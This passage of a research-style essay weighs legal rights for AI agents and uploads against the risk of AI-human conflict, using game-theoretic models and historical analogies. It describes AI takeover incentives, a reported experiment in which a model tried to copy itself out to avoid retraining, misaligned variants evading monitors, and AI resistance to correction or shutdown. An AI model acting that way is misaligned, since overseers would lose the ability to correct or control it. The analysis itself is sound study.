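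Economic dependence might make peace an equilibrium even without new rights, but moderate dependence may not be enough. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a draft post on the Effective Altruism Forum, changes the payoffs of the original game to reflect economic ties, using invented numbers. With moderate ties, agents help to run supply chains and power grids, but humans control the power plants and data centres. Peace is worth 3,500 to each side, but attacking while humans stay peaceful is worth 4,000 to the agents, so both sides still attack. With deep ties, the agents rely on humans to maintain and expand their data centres. Peace is then worth 4,000 to each side, while attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 3,000 to the agents and 2,000 to humans. Peace becomes an equilibrium, and the agents need to be only about 33% confident that humans will not attack for peace to be their better choice.

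### The trust-or-strike game

An agent might attack because it fears deletion or because it wants more resources. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, concentrates on the fear of deletion. In this model, an agent earns 1 point in every period in which it runs, and humans have a chance *p* of shutting it down for good after each one. The agent can instead take over, which costs *C* points and always succeeds. A discount factor *γ* measures its patience: at 0.99, a point in the next period is worth 0.99 of a point now. The two choices are worth:

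- staying peaceful: 1 / (1 − *γ*(1 − *p*))
- taking over: *γ* / (1 − *γ*) − *C*

With *γ* at 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown, staying peaceful is worth about 50 points to the agent, and taking over is worth 99 minus whatever it loses in the takeover. The agent will therefore take over if it would lose less than about 49 points. A less patient agent, with *γ* at 0.9, would give up less than 4 points to escape a 10% risk of shutdown.

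Saklakov then gives humans a choice too. They can trust the agent or strike first, and the agent can cooperate or fight. If the agent would lose by fighting humans who trusted it, peace is an equilibrium, although mutual attack can be one too. If it would lose nothing by fighting them, Saklakov concludes that peace cannot last, because humans will foresee the betrayal and strike first. Saklakov's main remedy is alignment, modeled as an enormous loss to the agent if it harms humans.

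But Saklakov keeps the risk of shutdown fixed even when humans choose to trust the agent. If trust reduced the risk to zero, staying peaceful would be worth 100 points and taking over at most 99, so even a free takeover would be a mistake. The result also depends on the assumption that a takeover always succeeds. If it failed half the time and failure meant the agent's destruction, a free takeover would be worth 49.5 points, slightly less than staying peaceful under the original 1% risk.

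Saklakov's model therefore gives some support to a right not to be deleted, provided that agents believe humans will respect it. However, the agent in that model earns the same after a takeover as before, so it has no reason to want anything that humans own. Salib and Goldstein's agents do want what humans own, so they would attack even humans who left them alone. Protection from deletion would not prevent those attacks, but trade might.

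### A synthetic social contract

*Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) proposes a "synthetic social contract" that would offer AI agents both protection and property. Sekatskaya, a philosopher, argues that developers now in effect tell AI systems to share the developers' values or be destroyed. This threat can work only while developers can detect disobedience and overpower the system, which she thinks will be impossible once AI is much more intelligent than humans. Until then, the threat rewards systems for hiding what they want.

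As evidence, she cites a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus faced training that conflicted with its values. In one setting, it tried to copy itself to an outside server 35–80% of the time, compared with 0.5% when it had no information about the new training. The model is old, and its written reasoning was more about protecting its values, such as concern for animals, than about survival. An agent like that would want a right not to be retrained as well as a right not to be deleted. If it had a right not to be retrained, developers could no longer correct its goals without its consent.

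Under the contract, deleting a qualifying agent would be a crime. The agent would own its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computing power it needs to exist, and nobody could take these away. In return, it would pay taxes and be liable for harm. Sekatskaya gives several reasons why agents might keep to the contract even after becoming very powerful. They might have come to share some human values. Agents that benefited from the contract would help suppress any that rebelled. A war would also endanger the chip factories and power stations that agents need.

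The last of these reasons holds only until robots can run the factories. Mutual policing could fail if the strongest agents rebelled together. Sekatskaya accepts that no contract can guarantee peace, but she thinks a permanent struggle for control is certain to fail. Her claim seems too strong, since developers might learn to align AI systems before losing the ability to control them.

Salib and Goldstein would withhold some of what this contract offers. They oppose giving agents a right to improve or copy themselves, because sudden growth in agents' power could destroy the balance that makes trade attractive. They also oppose broad privacy rights, which would let agents hide their strength. Sekatskaya wants agents to be free to modify themselves, and would judge them by whether they obey the law instead of inspecting their thoughts. Agents would have more to lose by breaking her contract,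 but humans would find it harder to tell whether agents were preparing to break it. Guaranteeing computing power could also become unaffordable if every copy of an agent were entitled to its own supply. Sekatskaya leaves the treatment of copies to later debate.

### If agents use their rights to grow stronger

Salib and Goldstein expect rights to make a difference only for agents that are roughly as powerful as humans. But such an agent could use its earnings to become overwhelmingly strong, and so lose its reason to trade. If that happened, rights would have delayed a war that humans might have won until they were sure to lose it.

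To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. Agents could not invest in weapons or political influence, or improve themselves without human oversight, and they might have to report how they used their computing power. Fines would depend on how much power an offence had helped the agent gain, even if it had not yet harmed anyone. Property makes such fines possible by giving agents something to lose. Humans could also prepare ways to make war damaging for agents, such as a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency.

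Salib and Goldstein conclude that where rights make any difference, they are much more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it. This conclusion depends on their premise that war is almost certain without rights. Suppose humans have a 50% chance of winning a war now and no chance of winning one later. If war is certain without rights, granting rights is safer as long as trade has more than a 50% chance of keeping the peace permanently. But if the chance of war without rights is only 20%, humans already have a 90% chance of either avoiding war or winning it, so granting rights is safer only if trade has more than a 90% chance of keeping the peace.

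### Losing control without a war

Humans could also lose control peacefully. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) discusses *disenfranchisement*, a form of disempowerment in which AI systems come to play the key role in deciding humanity's future. Property rights could speed this up. Suppose AI agents own 1% of all wealth, and their holdings grow by 30% a year while humans' holdings grow by 5%. The agents would own half of all wealth in about 22 years. Every sale could have benefited both sides, so in Salib and Goldstein's model this would count as success.

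*How to Count AIs* (2026) considers a similar objection to its own proposal for "A-corps", companies through which AI agents would act. It accepts that AI might come to control a large part of the economy, and suggests that some of the protection against this would have to be political. But such protection works only if wealthy agents cannot buy political influence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues, more hopefully, that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems.

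The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Harari, the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman and the physicist Max Tegmark are among the critics who worry that legal rights for AIs would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous one. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reply that US law already allows the state to restrict people's freedom for public safety, through quarantine, involuntary commitment and detention before trial. They distinguish a kill switch, which would destroy an agent, from an off-switch, which would suspend it and save its state. Courts might object to a kill switch, but they could allow an off-switch in almost every case that matters for safety. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) similarly argues that taking an AI offline temporarily need not harm it permanently, and that a stable legal status could encourage it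 to cooperate.

Replacing deletion with suspension could also make an agent less willing to fight. In Saklakov's example, the patient agent would give up as many as 49 points to escape a 1% risk of permanent shutdown. If each shutdown lasted only 20 periods, staying peaceful would be worth about 85 points instead of 50, and the agent would give up only about 14 to escape the risk. This assumes the agent trusts humans to switch it back on, since a permanent pause would be no better for it than deletion.

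Alexander and Simon also point out that giving AIs the kind of rights companies have would avoid the off-switch problem, because the state can dissolve a company but may not revoke the fundamental rights of a natural person such as a human. Company-style rights would leave humans in control, but an agent that the state could dissolve at will would have little reason to feel safe. They suggest that in life-or-death conflicts, only the rights of natural persons may reliably lead to cooperation. They do not support such rights for current systems, and regard their proposal as a backup in case a ban on building more person-like systems fails.

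*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) argues that most legal systems could make AI a legal person but none has to, and that all should refrain for now because legal personhood would obscure questions of accountability and moral status. It also asks whether humanity will still control who counts as a legal person if machines become legal persons themselves. Waiting keeps that control for now but gives up the early signal of goodwill that Salib and Goldstein want humans to send.

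### Uploads and legal personhood

The argument for rights is different for uploads, because they could claim to be natural persons already. Alexander and Simon explain that a state issuing a birth certificate recognises a natural person rather than creating one. They mention sentience and the capacity for self-governance as common criteria for personhood. A conscious upload of a citizen would meet both, and would remember having a passport and a bank account. Unlike an AI agent, it would be asking to keep its rights rather than to gain new ones. Laws that limit personhood to living humans could still defeat the claim.

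Promises to uploads might also be more credible than promises to AI agents. Humans who hoped to upload themselves, or whose relatives had been uploaded, would have a personal reason to oppose repealing uploads' rights. Salib and Goldstein's argument that humans gain little from granting negative rights would not apply to these voters, because they would be protecting themselves and their families.

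Withholding other rights from uploads would be harder to justify. Salib and Goldstein suggest that denying AI agents privacy may not wrong them if they do not value it for its own sake, but uploads would value it as much as the people they were copied from. Suspension would also harm an upload more than an AI agent. An upload switched off for five years would lose no subjective time, but it would miss five years of its daughter's childhood.

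Speed could weaken the incentive to trade. Suppose an upload runs a thousand times faster than a human and cares 1% less about each subjective year than about the one before. It would value a payment due in one calendar year at about 1/23,000 of the same payment today. Years of future trade with humans would then be worth almost nothing to it compared with something it could seize immediately. A war that took months to bring gains would be just as unattractive, so the main temptation would be quick theft, such as taking over a data centre. AI agents could be equally impatient, but developers might be able to train them to care about the distant future.

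The strongest opposition to the right to continued existence would come from employers, whom Hanson expects to rely mostly on short-lived copies. If the law treated ending a copy as killing a person, firms would have to keep every copy running or store it with a real prospect of waking it.

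## What protects humans when stronger agents no longer need them

Salib and Goldstein's case for legal rights rests on trade, so it applies only to AI agents that can still gain something from humans. Much stronger agents might gain nothing. David Hume considered a similar imbalance, with humans as the stronger side, in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined a species living among humans that can reason but is too weak, in body and mind, to resist them or make them feel its resentment. Hume thought the laws of humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but justice would not apply. The creatures would have no property rights, since "our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions".

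Hume believed rules of justice, such as respect for property, exist only because they are useful. People who had unlimited amounts of everything would never have invented property, and people escaping a shipwreck ignore it. The rules are also useless to anyone who can take whatever they want from weaker creatures without inconvenience. In *Hume on Resentment*, the philosopher Annette Baier points out that these creatures can obey, give up their possessions and resent their position, but have no part in the conventions that create rights. Unaugmented humans might live on similar terms among much stronger agents.

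Hume's own examples suggest that gentle treatment would be unreliable. He writes that Europeans felt so superior to "barbarous Indians" that they abandoned both justice and humanity towards them. In his account, women often did better because, although men acting together were strong enough to deny them all property, women could usually break up the men's alliance and win a share of the rights. Humans with personal ties to particular uploads or AI agents might divide a stronger side in the same way.

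Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people are roughly equal, because even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or joining with others. Everyone therefore has something to fear from everyone else, and a reason to want peace. Enhanced humans would still be vulnerable in this way, but uploads with backups would be much less so, and an AI system that guarded its own power stations might have nothing to fear from humans.

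One reply to Hume is that justice does not depend on the power to retaliate. A baby cannot punish someone who steals its inheritance, but most people would call the theft unjust, not merely unkind. On this view, Hume explained why selfish people respect the property of their equals, but not who has rights. The reply is convincing about what stronger agents would owe to humans, and about what humans owe to digital minds too weak to resist them. It is less useful for predicting how stronger agents would behave. Babies are safe because adults care about them and enforce the law on their behalf, and humans could not count on either from agents that were indifferent to them.

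### Independence, leverage and alignment

Mohseni models the conditions under which a stronger AI would leave humans at least as well off as they were before AI. Humans and the AI population divide one unit of resources between them, and four quantities affect the division:

- *Capability* (*κ*) is how much the AI achieves of its own goal with each unit of resources.
- *Independence* (*θ*) is the fraction of its full productivity that the AI keeps without human help. At 0 it can produce nothing alone, and at 1 it does not need humans.
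- *Leverage* is the power to withhold what the other side needs, or to impose costs on it.
- *Alignment* (*α*) is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the AI gives to human welfare compared with its own goal.

The model's two baselines for humans are life without AI and the *disagreement point*, which is what humans end up with if bargaining fails. The disagreement point can be much worse, since humans might lose land and energy to the AI through war or by being outbid. If human welfare was 100 before AI and would be 50 if bargaining failed, humans should accept a deal that gives them 60, even though they would be better off if nobody had built the AI. In bargaining theory, each side is assured of only its disagreement point, so a peaceful, voluntary deal can still leave humans with less than they had before AI.

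AI also makes the resources humans hold more productive. In Mohseni's formula, human welfare is 1 − e<sup>−*sx*</sup>, where *x* is the humans' share of resources and *s* is how productive those resources are. Before AI, *x* and *s* are both 1, so human welfare is about 0.63. If AI raises *s* to 10, the share *h* that gives humans the same welfare is a tenth.

### What humans can get by exchange

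Suppose first that the AI does not care about humans at all. It can produce *θκ* alone, or *κ*(1 − *x*) if it gives humans a share *x* in return for their help. It gains from their help only if *x* is less than 1 − *θ*. Since humans need at least *h* to be as well off as before, exchange can protect them only if

*θ* < 1 − *h*

If *h* is a tenth, the AI's independence must be below 0.9, assuming that sustaining human workers and institutions takes no more than a tenth of the resources.

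| AI independence | Largest share the AI would give humans | Human welfare at that share, compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 157% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 137% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 100% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 62% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |

The condition does not include the AI's capability, because a more capable AI produces more both with and without human help. Comparative advantage means that humans add something to what the AI can produce, so independence is below 1. This alone does not protect them, because they must add more than the share they need. In the table, humans who still contribute 5% of the AI's output are worse off than before.

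The second column is also a maximum. Competition between AIs for human partners could push the humans' share up to that level but no further, and an AI with strong bargaining power would offer much less. If an AI needs to give humans only 5% of resources to keep them working, and they would be even worse off without a deal, an AI with all the bargaining power would give them 5%, even if it could produce nothing without them. On one path Mohseni works through, from weak and dependent AI to strong and independent AI, exchange stops protecting humans 27% of the way along because the AI's bargaining power has grown, while its independence does not pass the limit until 63%.

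Humans also need to act together. If several groups can supply the same thing, the AI can play them off against each other until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. In another of Mohseni's examples, 5% of humans control the computing supply chain that the AI depends on. This elite stays above its pre-AI welfare, without any alignment, until the AI's independence passes 0.92. Everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 to do the same, even when independence is only 0.5, because the example assumes that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. Controlling chips, which is often proposed as a way to keep AI safe, would give the leverage to whoever controlled the chips.

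The other kind of leverage is the ability to do damage, which is the basis of Hobbes's rough equality. If the AI needs nothing from humans, humans can keep their former welfare only if they can destroy more than a fraction *h* of the AI's maximum output. Suppose they can destroy 20 units. If the AI's capability is 100, that is 20% of its maximum output, which is enough when *h* is 10%. If its capability is 1,000, the same damage is only 2%, which is far too little.

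Mohseni recommends preserving the ability to impose such costs, because it would be the only leverage left once the AI no longer depended on humans. But an AI that did not need humans and could be hurt by them would have a strong reason to disarm them. Goldstein's worries about shifting power would also apply, since humans would know that their threat was weakening and might carry it out early.

### How much the AI would have to care

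Without leverage, humans have to rely on alignment. In the example, when humans have just the tenth of resources they need, a little more is worth about 3.7 to them per unit, while it is worth *κ* to the AI's own goal. An AI with all the bargaining power would therefore leave humans at least as well off as before only if

*α* > *κ* / (*κ* + 3.7)

An AI with less bargaining power might need less alignment, but never less than *κh* / (*κh* + 0.63).

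| AI capability | Alignment needed, AI with all the bargaining power | Minimum under any division of bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.994 |

Nobody could test whether a real system's alignment was 0.96. As Mohseni acknowledges, the numbers depend on the units the model uses for the AI's output and human welfare. If the unit of output were ten times larger, a capability of 100 would become 10, and the same AI would need an alignment of only 0.73. The rise in required alignment as capability grows is more meaningful than any single figure. A more capable AI sacrifices more of its own goal for each unit of resources it leaves to humans, so it has to care more about them to make the sacrifice.

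What the AI cares about may also differ from what humans want. A developer might train it to maximise people's reported satisfaction, which only partly tracks how well their lives are going. In the model, if half of what the AI cares about is human welfare and the other half is a fixed quantity that it cannot change, an alignment of 0.97 works like one of 0.94, which would no longer be enough at a capability of 100.

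Partial alignment can make a breakdown more likely than no alignment would. Mohseni considers humans who must decide whether to halt AI development before the AI becomes stronger and more independent. In a numerical example covering many possible futures, if the AI has no alignment, humans halt development in 65% of cases even though some later deal would have been better for both sides. This share rises to 86% at an alignment of 0.8, then falls to 43% at 0.99 and to zero at 0.998. It rises at first because a fairly well-aligned AI initially gives humans a good deal, so they have more to lose when its power grows.

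### Why alignment might not last

AI developers copy, modify and retire models, so the AI population changes over time. Mohseni supposes that variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves humans a share *a*, and a misaligned one leaves them nothing. Monitors detect a misaligned variant with probability *q* and then remove a fraction *σ* of its resources. Misaligned variants spread if

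*σq* < *a*

Suppose that in each round of growth, aligned AI variants leave humans a tenth of their resources, while monitors catch 10% of misaligned variants and take half of what they have. Misaligned variants then keep 95% of their resources on average, while aligned ones keep 90%. If misaligned variants start with 1% of all AI resources, they will have half after about 85 rounds. To stop their share from growing, monitors would have to catch more than 20% of them, or take everything from slightly more than 10%.

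If the monitors are AI systems from the same population, detection gets worse as misaligned variants spread among them. Suppose monitors would catch 40% of misaligned variants if all the monitors were aligned, and would take half the resources of each variant they caught. Misaligned variants would then die out if they made up less than half of the population, but take over if they made up more. Mohseni therefore recommends finding monitors outside the population they watch.

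This result fits a future in which AI agents own and reinvest property better than the present. Today, a model spreads because a company decides to run more copies of it, and companies have reasons to avoid models that cheat their customers. Mohseni counts losing customers and being retired by developers as sanctions, so market pressure could keep the average penalty high, though customers can leave a model over its misbehaviour only if they notice it.

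Selection could also weaken the family ties that uploads start with. An upload who sent a tenth of her income to her biological family would have less to spend on copies than one who sent nothing. Within a few generations of copying, most uploads might descend from people who never felt much obligation to anyone.

### Whether humans would become cheap to keep

Very unequal partnerships can last a long time in nature. The mitochondria in animal cells descend from free-living bacteria and have survived even though most of their genes have moved to the host's nucleus. But Mohseni argues that such partners survive because the host still needs them. The microbe *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do their essential work. The number of working horses fell once tractors and cars replaced them. Domesticated animals can also survive because people control their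 breeding, but few humans would want to live on those terms.

A more promising objection is that keeping humans would take almost none of a vastly richer world's resources. Shulman and Bostrom made a similar point when they proposed giving humans a tiny share. Mohseni agrees that growth reduces the share needed to satisfy humans, but points out that this gives an indifferent AI no reason to provide it. An unaligned AI that was completely independent of humans and had nothing to fear would still do slightly better by keeping everything.

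Growth reduces the amount of alignment required. Suppose capability rises from 100 to 1,000, and resources in human hands also become ten times more productive. Humans need only 1% of resources instead of 10%, and the alignment required stays at 0.96 instead of rising to 0.996. This depends on technology continuing to reduce the land, food and energy a human life takes, which it can do only up to a point.

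An AI might also have goals that it can fully satisfy. If its goal were to keep a single city's trains running on time, it would have little use for another continent's resources. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters, first with goals that become more valuable to pursue as capability grows, and then with goals that do not. The AI needed an alignment of at least 0.9 in about 42% of cases with the first kind of goal and in none with the second. Exchange alone protected humans in about 37% of cases with either kind. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities, but they show how much of the pessimism about alignment comes from assuming insatiable goals.

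Satiable goals would not be enough on their own if humans also wanted to be able to correct the AI. Even a modest goal gives the AI some reason to resist correction, because correction might replace the goal. Suppose the power to correct the AI accounted for a quarter of human welfare, and humans with full control would change a completely satisfied AI's goal half of the time. The AI would then need an alignment of about 0.67 to accept correction, however capable it was. The required alignment would be lower if people cared only about their standard of living.

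### Whether a self-sufficient AI would leave humans alone

An AI's independence from humans, which the case for pessimism treats as a danger, might also remove reasons to fight. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Matthew Barnett (2024) proposes legal rights for AI agents. He argues in the discussion below the post that as humans become less influential, harming them will become easier for AIs but also less important. He compares this to hunter-gatherers, who almost never get in the way of a modern person's plans because they control so little. If they ran the world's major governments, people who disagreed with their policies would have a reason to oppose them.

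One objection is that stronger agents could kill humans without regarding them as rivals, as people kill wild animals when they clear a forest to build on it. Barnett gives three reasons to expect humans to fare better. Unlike animals, humans can negotiate, plan and sign agreements. AIs might want norms that protect less capable agents, since today's AIs could one day be weak compared with newer ones. Humans could also upload or enhance themselves to keep up.

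These reasons differ in strength. The first, the ability to negotiate, helps little without leverage, since Hume's creatures could presumably have negotiated too. The second is close to Hanson's argument about uploads that expect to retire, and has the same weakness, because AIs could protect old AIs and exclude humans. The third may save some individuals, but only by turning them into something other than unaugmented humans.

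A commenter on the post objects that a peaceful settlement could amount to extortion. AIs that could take everything by force might demand most of what humans own in return for sparing them. The terms would get worse as the humans' position weakened, until the final offer was a painless death in exchange for not resisting. In bargaining theory, even that deal would be better for humans than a war they were certain to lose. Barnett replies that AIs would create so much new wealth that humans would still be better off than if AIs had never existed, and he expects people to get at least a comfortable retirement.

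Mohseni's two baselines show why this reply is incomplete. New wealth makes it possible for everyone to gain, but bargaining guarantees humans only their disagreement point, which extortion can push far below their former welfare. Still, Mohseni accepts part of Barnett's case. If the AI could get everything it wanted without touching what humans have, humans would keep their pre-AI welfare even if bargaining failed. Barnett is therefore most likely to be right about AIs with modest goals or AIs that went somewhere humans do not live. An AI that wanted ever more energy and land could still outbid humans for both.

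### Whether institutions could bind the strong

Courts often protect people who could not protect themselves. Hanson hopes that shared law would do this for humans, and Salib and Goldstein want to give AI agents a stake in it by letting them make contracts and own property. Mohseni replies that once AIs stop depending on humans, they no longer gain from trading with them. Law could keep protecting humans only if someone enforced it. If the enforcer were another AI, humans would depend on how much that AI cared about them. An AI's built-in refusal to break the law would itself be a kind of alignment.

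Most humans obey the law partly because they care about doing what others consider right. The commenter who raised extortion guesses that about 1% of people are sociopaths who lack this motive. The other 99% make it possible to find honest judges, police officers and tax inspectors. If nearly every agent obeyed rules only when it benefited them, someone would have to watch the enforcers too. Barnett answers that many habits people think of as human nature, such as honouring contracts, spread because they helped people cooperate, and that AI agents in similar situations should adopt them for the same reason.

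This may hold between AIs of similar strength, but humans would also need the agents to extend those habits to people who could offer them little. Uploads might do so from memory and affection. AI agents would have to learn to do so in training, so institutions could supplement alignment but probably could not replace it.

If AI remained a tool with no goals of its own, its owners would be the stronger party. Other people's leverage over them would shrink as machines replaced workers and soldiers, and alignment in the model would mean how much the owners cared about everyone else. A billionaire with a perfectly obedient robot army could be as dangerous to other people as a misaligned AI with the same robots.

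### Losing influence without a fight

Humans might also lose their influence without any AI or owner setting out to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they rely on human work and thought. A government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content, and a company needs people to work for it and buy its products. If AI replaced people in these roles one by one, institutions would have less and less reason to serve them. The conference version of the paper, *Position*, adds artistic creation and companionship to these roles.

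The change could happen gradually, without a sudden jump in AI ability or a coordinated betrayal. People would lose first their jobs and then their part in business decisions. AI-made films, arguments and friends would increasingly shape what people believed and wanted. The state might run more efficiently than ever while citizens had less say in it. These losses could reinforce one another, since companies that no longer needed workers could lobby governments that no longer depended on their taxes. States that depend little on their citizens' taxes, such as some oil exporters, already tend to be less accountable to them, which is a weak precedent.

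A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* thinks a few humans are more likely to gain great power than all humans are to lose it. Shareholders today often have little idea what their companies are doing, but they still receive the profits. The critic asks how they would lose their purchasing power, and why no politician would win an election by promising to feed people instead of building gold statues for AI gods. A coauthor of the paper replies that AIs might gain rights, and expects the critic's assumption that they won't to be the first to fail.

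Competition might also push owners to give up control. Suppose one company tells its AI to win by any means, and a rival tells its AI to win while keeping human managers in charge. The first AI has fewer constraints, so the company using it may survive even as its managers lose their influence. But owners can delegate every decision and still collect dividends, as long as courts enforce their claims. There is therefore a good case that disempowerment would be uneven. People who own nothing would lose their leverage either way.

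In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) doubts that people would lose their influence so quietly. He objects that accounts such as Kulveit's describe only feedback that makes things worse and leave out how people would resist as they noticed what was happening. Expectations can also change events before the technology does. A rumour that a sound bank will fail can ruin it, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Fear that AI is about to make humans powerless could likewise lead to bans, mass movements or violence while humans were still firmly in charge. Jedlička calls such a sudden social break a "social singularity".

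The campaign to ban superintelligence and the local fights over data centres suggest that he is right about resistance. If so, a peaceful slide into powerlessness is less likely and open conflict more likely. Resistance would also work much better early, while people are still needed. Dockworkers can close a port by walking out, but a strike wouldn't stop a port run entirely by machines.

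## What historical analogies show

Past strikes are a poor guide to ports run by machines, and other historical analogies can fail in the same way. Checking an analogy means naming the causal mechanism the two cases share and then looking for a difference that could reverse the result. For example, uploads held as property would resemble slaves, but their owners could pause them or restore them from backups, which no slave owner could do.

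Famous cases also tend to be unusual. Only one slave revolt in the Americas founded a state, and historians have written far more about it than about most of the revolts that failed.

### Slavery, the peculium and revolt

Roman law treated slaves as property, even though they could make their own decisions. Heine and Quintavalla (2023), in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*, explain that the number of slaves in Rome rose sharply after the second century BC, and that many owners put slaves in charge of shops and ships. A slave had no legal personality, so a supplier could not sue him, and his contracts did not bind his master. Suppliers became reluctant to deal with slaves, which also hurt the masters' business.

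Roman magistrates gradually introduced six remedies against masters for their slaves' debts. Three of them made the master fully liable, for instance when he had appointed the slave to manage a shop. The others limited the master's liability, mostly through the *peculium*, a fund that the master legally owned but the slave managed as his own. Suppose a slave with a peculium of 1,000 coins owed a supplier 1,500 and his master 400. Under the ordinary rule, the master took his 400 first, which left 600 for the supplier. Another remedy, for cases where the master knew about the trading, made the two share in proportion to their claims, so the supplier got about 790 and the master about 210.

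The legal scholar Ugo Pagallo has suggested a similar fund for robots, as Izumo notes in *Digital Specific Property of Robots*. In both cases, an owner cannot supervise every decision, and strangers will not trade unless somebody pays for mistakes. Such a fund suits AI agents well because it works whether or not the agent feels anything. Heine and Quintavalla take ideas about liability from Roman law but do not treat it as a blueprint, partly because slaves were people.

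The peculium, a fund that a master let a slave manage, existed mainly for the benefit of masters and their customers. It also gave slaves something to lose, and many saved up to buy their freedom. In that respect it is the closest precedent for Salib and Goldstein's plan to give AI agents property, except that a master could take the fund back. It did not prevent revolts. In 73 BC, Spartacus and about 70 other gladiators escaped from a training school, tens of thousands of people joined them, and Rome needed two years to defeat them. Many of the recruits were farm slaves and herdsmen, who probably had little property to protect. Partial rights may have kept the slaves who ran businesses loyal, but there is no way to compare Rome with and without the peculium.

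The revolt that succeeded took place in Saint-Domingue, the French colony that became Haiti. It had about 500,000 enslaved people and 40,000 free people of colour, according to Macmillan's *Revolutionary Aspirations in Saint-Domingue*, and only about 30,000 whites. According to Popkin's *The Haitian Revolution (1791-1804)* (2014), the enslaved people of the northern plantations rose in August 1791, but their leaders did not at first demand the end of slavery. They asked for freedom for themselves and their families, and for a system in which everyone else would work three days a week for the master and three for themselves. The whites refused because they expected troops from France.

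The slaves of Saint-Domingue needed more than numbers to win their war. Popkin points out that the colony's whites, though heavily outnumbered, kept control until the French Revolution divided them and turned the free people of colour against them. In 1793, two French commissioners were losing a fight with local whites, so they promised freedom to any slave who joined their side. France abolished slavery in all its colonies the next year, partly because Britain was about to capture Saint-Domingue. It never applied the law in its two Indian Ocean colonies, which Britain did not threaten.

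Napoleon sent an army in 1802. Many of the rebel generals gave in, but much of the population kept fighting, especially once it became clear that France meant to restore slavery, as it had in Guadeloupe. Yellow fever killed a large part of the French army, war with Britain cut off its supplies, and Haiti declared independence on 1 January 1804.

Uploads fit the Haitian case best. They would remember being free, and would resent being property for the same reasons the people they were copied from would. The difference most likely to reverse the result is control of the hardware. A server's operator could stop every upload on it at once, a power planters never had over the enslaved people they depended on. Uploads would therefore need outside help even more than the Haitians did, perhaps from a rival state willing to host them. AI agents fit the case only if they want independence. Enhanced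 humans hardly fit it, since they would start out as citizens.

### Giving people the vote to prevent a revolt

The whites of Saint-Domingue refused a deal that would have left them most of what they had. British elites faced milder threats and chose to share power. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) ask why British elites did this when poorer voters were likely to tax them. Taxes did rise from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927.

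They argue that the elite feared revolution but could not prevent it by promising money, because they could stop paying once the crowds had gone home. Giving poor people the vote solved this commitment problem by letting them set future taxes themselves.

The timing of the British reforms fits this account. The Swing Riots, a wave of rural unrest, broke out in 1830. When Earl Grey introduced his reform bill the following year, he said he wanted to "prevent the necessity of revolution". The Reform Act of 1832 raised the electorate to 813,000, in a country of about 24 million. Riots broke out in Hyde Park in 1866, a year before the second act raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. A third act doubled it in 1884.

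A simplified version of their model shows when money is not enough to prevent a revolution. Suppose workers get 50 a year in normal times and 80 when the elite redistributes, and that a revolution would give them 65 a year permanently. They can threaten revolution only in some years, and they value each year at 90% of the one before. If the elite pays only when threatened, workers value the deal the same as a steady income of 53 + 27*q*, where *q* is the chance of a threat in any future year.

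| Chance of a threat in any future year | Value of payments made only under threat | Value of revolution | Value of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55.7 | 65 | 80 |
| 30% | 61.1 | 65 | 80 |
| 50% | 66.5 | 65 | 80 |
| 90% | 77.3 | 65 | 80 |

Payments prevent a revolution only if the chance of a threat is above about 44%. A group that is usually weak therefore needs the vote more than one that is always dangerous. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why the German elite, facing Europe's largest socialist party, created a welfare state but kept real power until 1919. Workers could expect the benefits to continue because the threat never went away.

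The exact threshold deserves little weight. Workers who expected to win the vote in the next crisis might accept money in this one, which would let the elite delay. Acemoglu and Robinson also published a correction to the article in 2018. Rival explanations for extending the vote include changing values, parties looking for new supporters, and pressure from the middle class. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that all of these probably contributed, especially to votes for women, but consider the threat of revolution the main reason for votes for poor men.

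The threat of revolution can also come from abroad. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* points out that the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany were followed by reforms in Denmark, Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. A revolt by digital minds in one country might similarly persuade other governments to make concessions.

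Uploads would want the vote for much the same reasons as British workers. The argument also applies to AI agents that want to run their own lives and can only sometimes threaten humans. If agents discovered a weakness in their developer's security that engineers would fix within a month, they would have little reason to accept a promise of better treatment that the developer could withdraw after the repair.

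Uploads' ability to copy themselves could reverse the result. British landowners could accept reform because it left them rich, since the number of new voters was limited and very high taxes would have led people to hide their income. If uploads could double their numbers every month, an elite that gave them equal votes might lose everything, and reform would then be no better for it than revolution. The model also assumes that nobody can take the vote back, but France introduced universal male suffrage after its 1848 revolution and removed 2.8 million men from the rolls in 1850.

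### Minorities that cannot trust a majority

Fearon has applied his theory of war to ethnic minorities as well as to states. One of his cases is Croatia, where Serbs made up about 12% of the population in 1991. While Croatia belonged to Yugoslavia, the federal government and army gave them some protection. After independence, they would face a Croatian government with its own army and police. Even if that government meant well, it could not guarantee how it or its successors would treat the Serbs once the state was stronger. Serbs in the Krajina region took up arms while the new state was still weak and the Yugoslav army would help them. They lost in 1995, and at least 150,000 fled.

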